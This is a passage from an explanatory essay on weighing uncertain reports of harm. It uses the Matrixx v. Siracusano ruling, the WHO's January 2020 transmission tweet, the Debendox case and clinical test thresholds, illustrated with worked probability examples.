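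In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a rule that reports of harm from a product can't matter to investors unless they are statistically significant. WilmerHale's *What You Need to Know* explains that information matters if a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the "total mix" of what is known. The National Law Review quotes the court's reasoning that doctors and regulators act on evidence of causation "that is not statistically significant", so investors sometimes would too. An investor may have reason to sell even if the product is harmless, because frightened customers will stop buying it.

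The court allowed the shareholders' lawsuit to go ahead without deciding whether Zicam destroys the sense of smell or whether they had proved fraud. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality* points out that companies need not disclose every report of harm, and that statistical significance is still relevant. The court also gave weight to a Matrixx press release suggesting that studies had cleared Zicam, although the company had done no studies of smell and the evidence at the time could not settle the question.

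### "No clear evidence" in January 2020

On 14 January 2020 the WHO tweeted that preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission" of the new coronavirus in Wuhan. The tweet accurately described what the authorities had reported. But "no clear evidence" here meant that investigators had barely had time to look, and it is easy to misread the phrase as "probably not".

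The outbreak had been public for only two weeks, and laboratories outside China had received the virus's genetic sequence only a few days earlier. The coronaviruses behind two earlier deadly outbreaks, SARS and MERS, had both spread between people. Suppose that an informed person therefore thought spread between people was 80% likely, and that the investigations had a 30% chance of finding clear evidence by then if it was happening. Finding no clear evidence would multiply the odds of 4 to 1 by 0.7, lowering the probability to about 74%.

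The WHO's practical advice was more cautious than its tweet. It had already told hospitals to protect staff who treated these patients against infection from droplets and contact, and on the day of the tweet one of its experts told reporters that limited spread between people was possible. Chinese officials confirmed such spread on 20 January, and researchers soon traced it back to mid-December. Nobody knows how much the tweet affected what governments or travellers did in those six days. A more useful tweet would have been, "We don't yet know whether it spreads between people, so hospitals should assume that it does."

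### When acting on a report does harm

Acting on every alarm would also do damage. McBride, for example, later blamed another morning-sickness drug, Debendox, for birth defects. The manufacturer stopped selling it in 1983 because of the cost of lawsuits. This time birth defects did not become rarer, and in the United States more women went into hospital with severe vomiting in pregnancy. An Australian tribunal found in 1993 that McBride had committed scientific fraud in related animal research. Because he had been right about thalidomide, his word on Debendox seemed better evidence than it was.

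A regulator who withdrew every drug after a suspicious report would have withdrawn all 24 drugs in Loke's 2024 survey because of 56 suspected reactions that no study has confirmed. Patients who depended on those drugs would have suffered. Research on false claims has drawbacks too. The first blinded trials of electromagnetic fields were worth doing because millions of people wanted an answer, but the later ones took time and volunteers from questions that were still open.

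The threshold formula can encourage overreaction. If someone claims that a food preservative will kill a million people, B is so large that almost any probability seems to justify a ban, and predicting two million deaths would lower the threshold further. But if he has no evidence, it may be just as likely that a ban would kill people through food poisoning, in which case the possible benefit and harm cancel out. The size of the claimed harm should matter only once some evidence favours the claim over its opposite, as McBride's three births did.

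### When to stop arguing and test

A test is useful only if its result could change what someone does. The National Academies describe a patient whose probability of disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. If the doctor would treat at 76% anyway, the test is pointless. Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), therefore gives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, test between the two, and treat without testing above the higher one.

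The woman with the rash should stop her heart tablet if the chance that it caused the rash is above 50%, and that chance is now 2%. A positive result on a test that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the tablet is to blame, would raise it only to about 16%, so she would keep taking the tablet whatever the result. If the test were right 99% of the time, a positive result would raise the chance to 67% and she should stop. That test would save about one life for every 2,000 women in her position, so it would be worth having if its own risk of death were lower than 1 in 2,000. The woman with hay fever should switch tablets without a test, because a test could at most spare her a 1 in 10,000 risk.

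Further argument is most wasteful when two people disagree about the prior probability and an easy test could bring their estimates together. Suppose a man thinks there is a 5% chance that the phone mast causes the hum, and his neighbour thinks there is a 90% chance. They test whether she can tell which nights the mast is on. If she does well enough that guessing would match her result only once in 1,000 times, and she would be certain to do that well if she were right about the mast, he should move to about 98% and she to nearly 100%. The test means a few nights of weaker signal. They could argue about their starting figures for much longer than that without learning anything about the mast.
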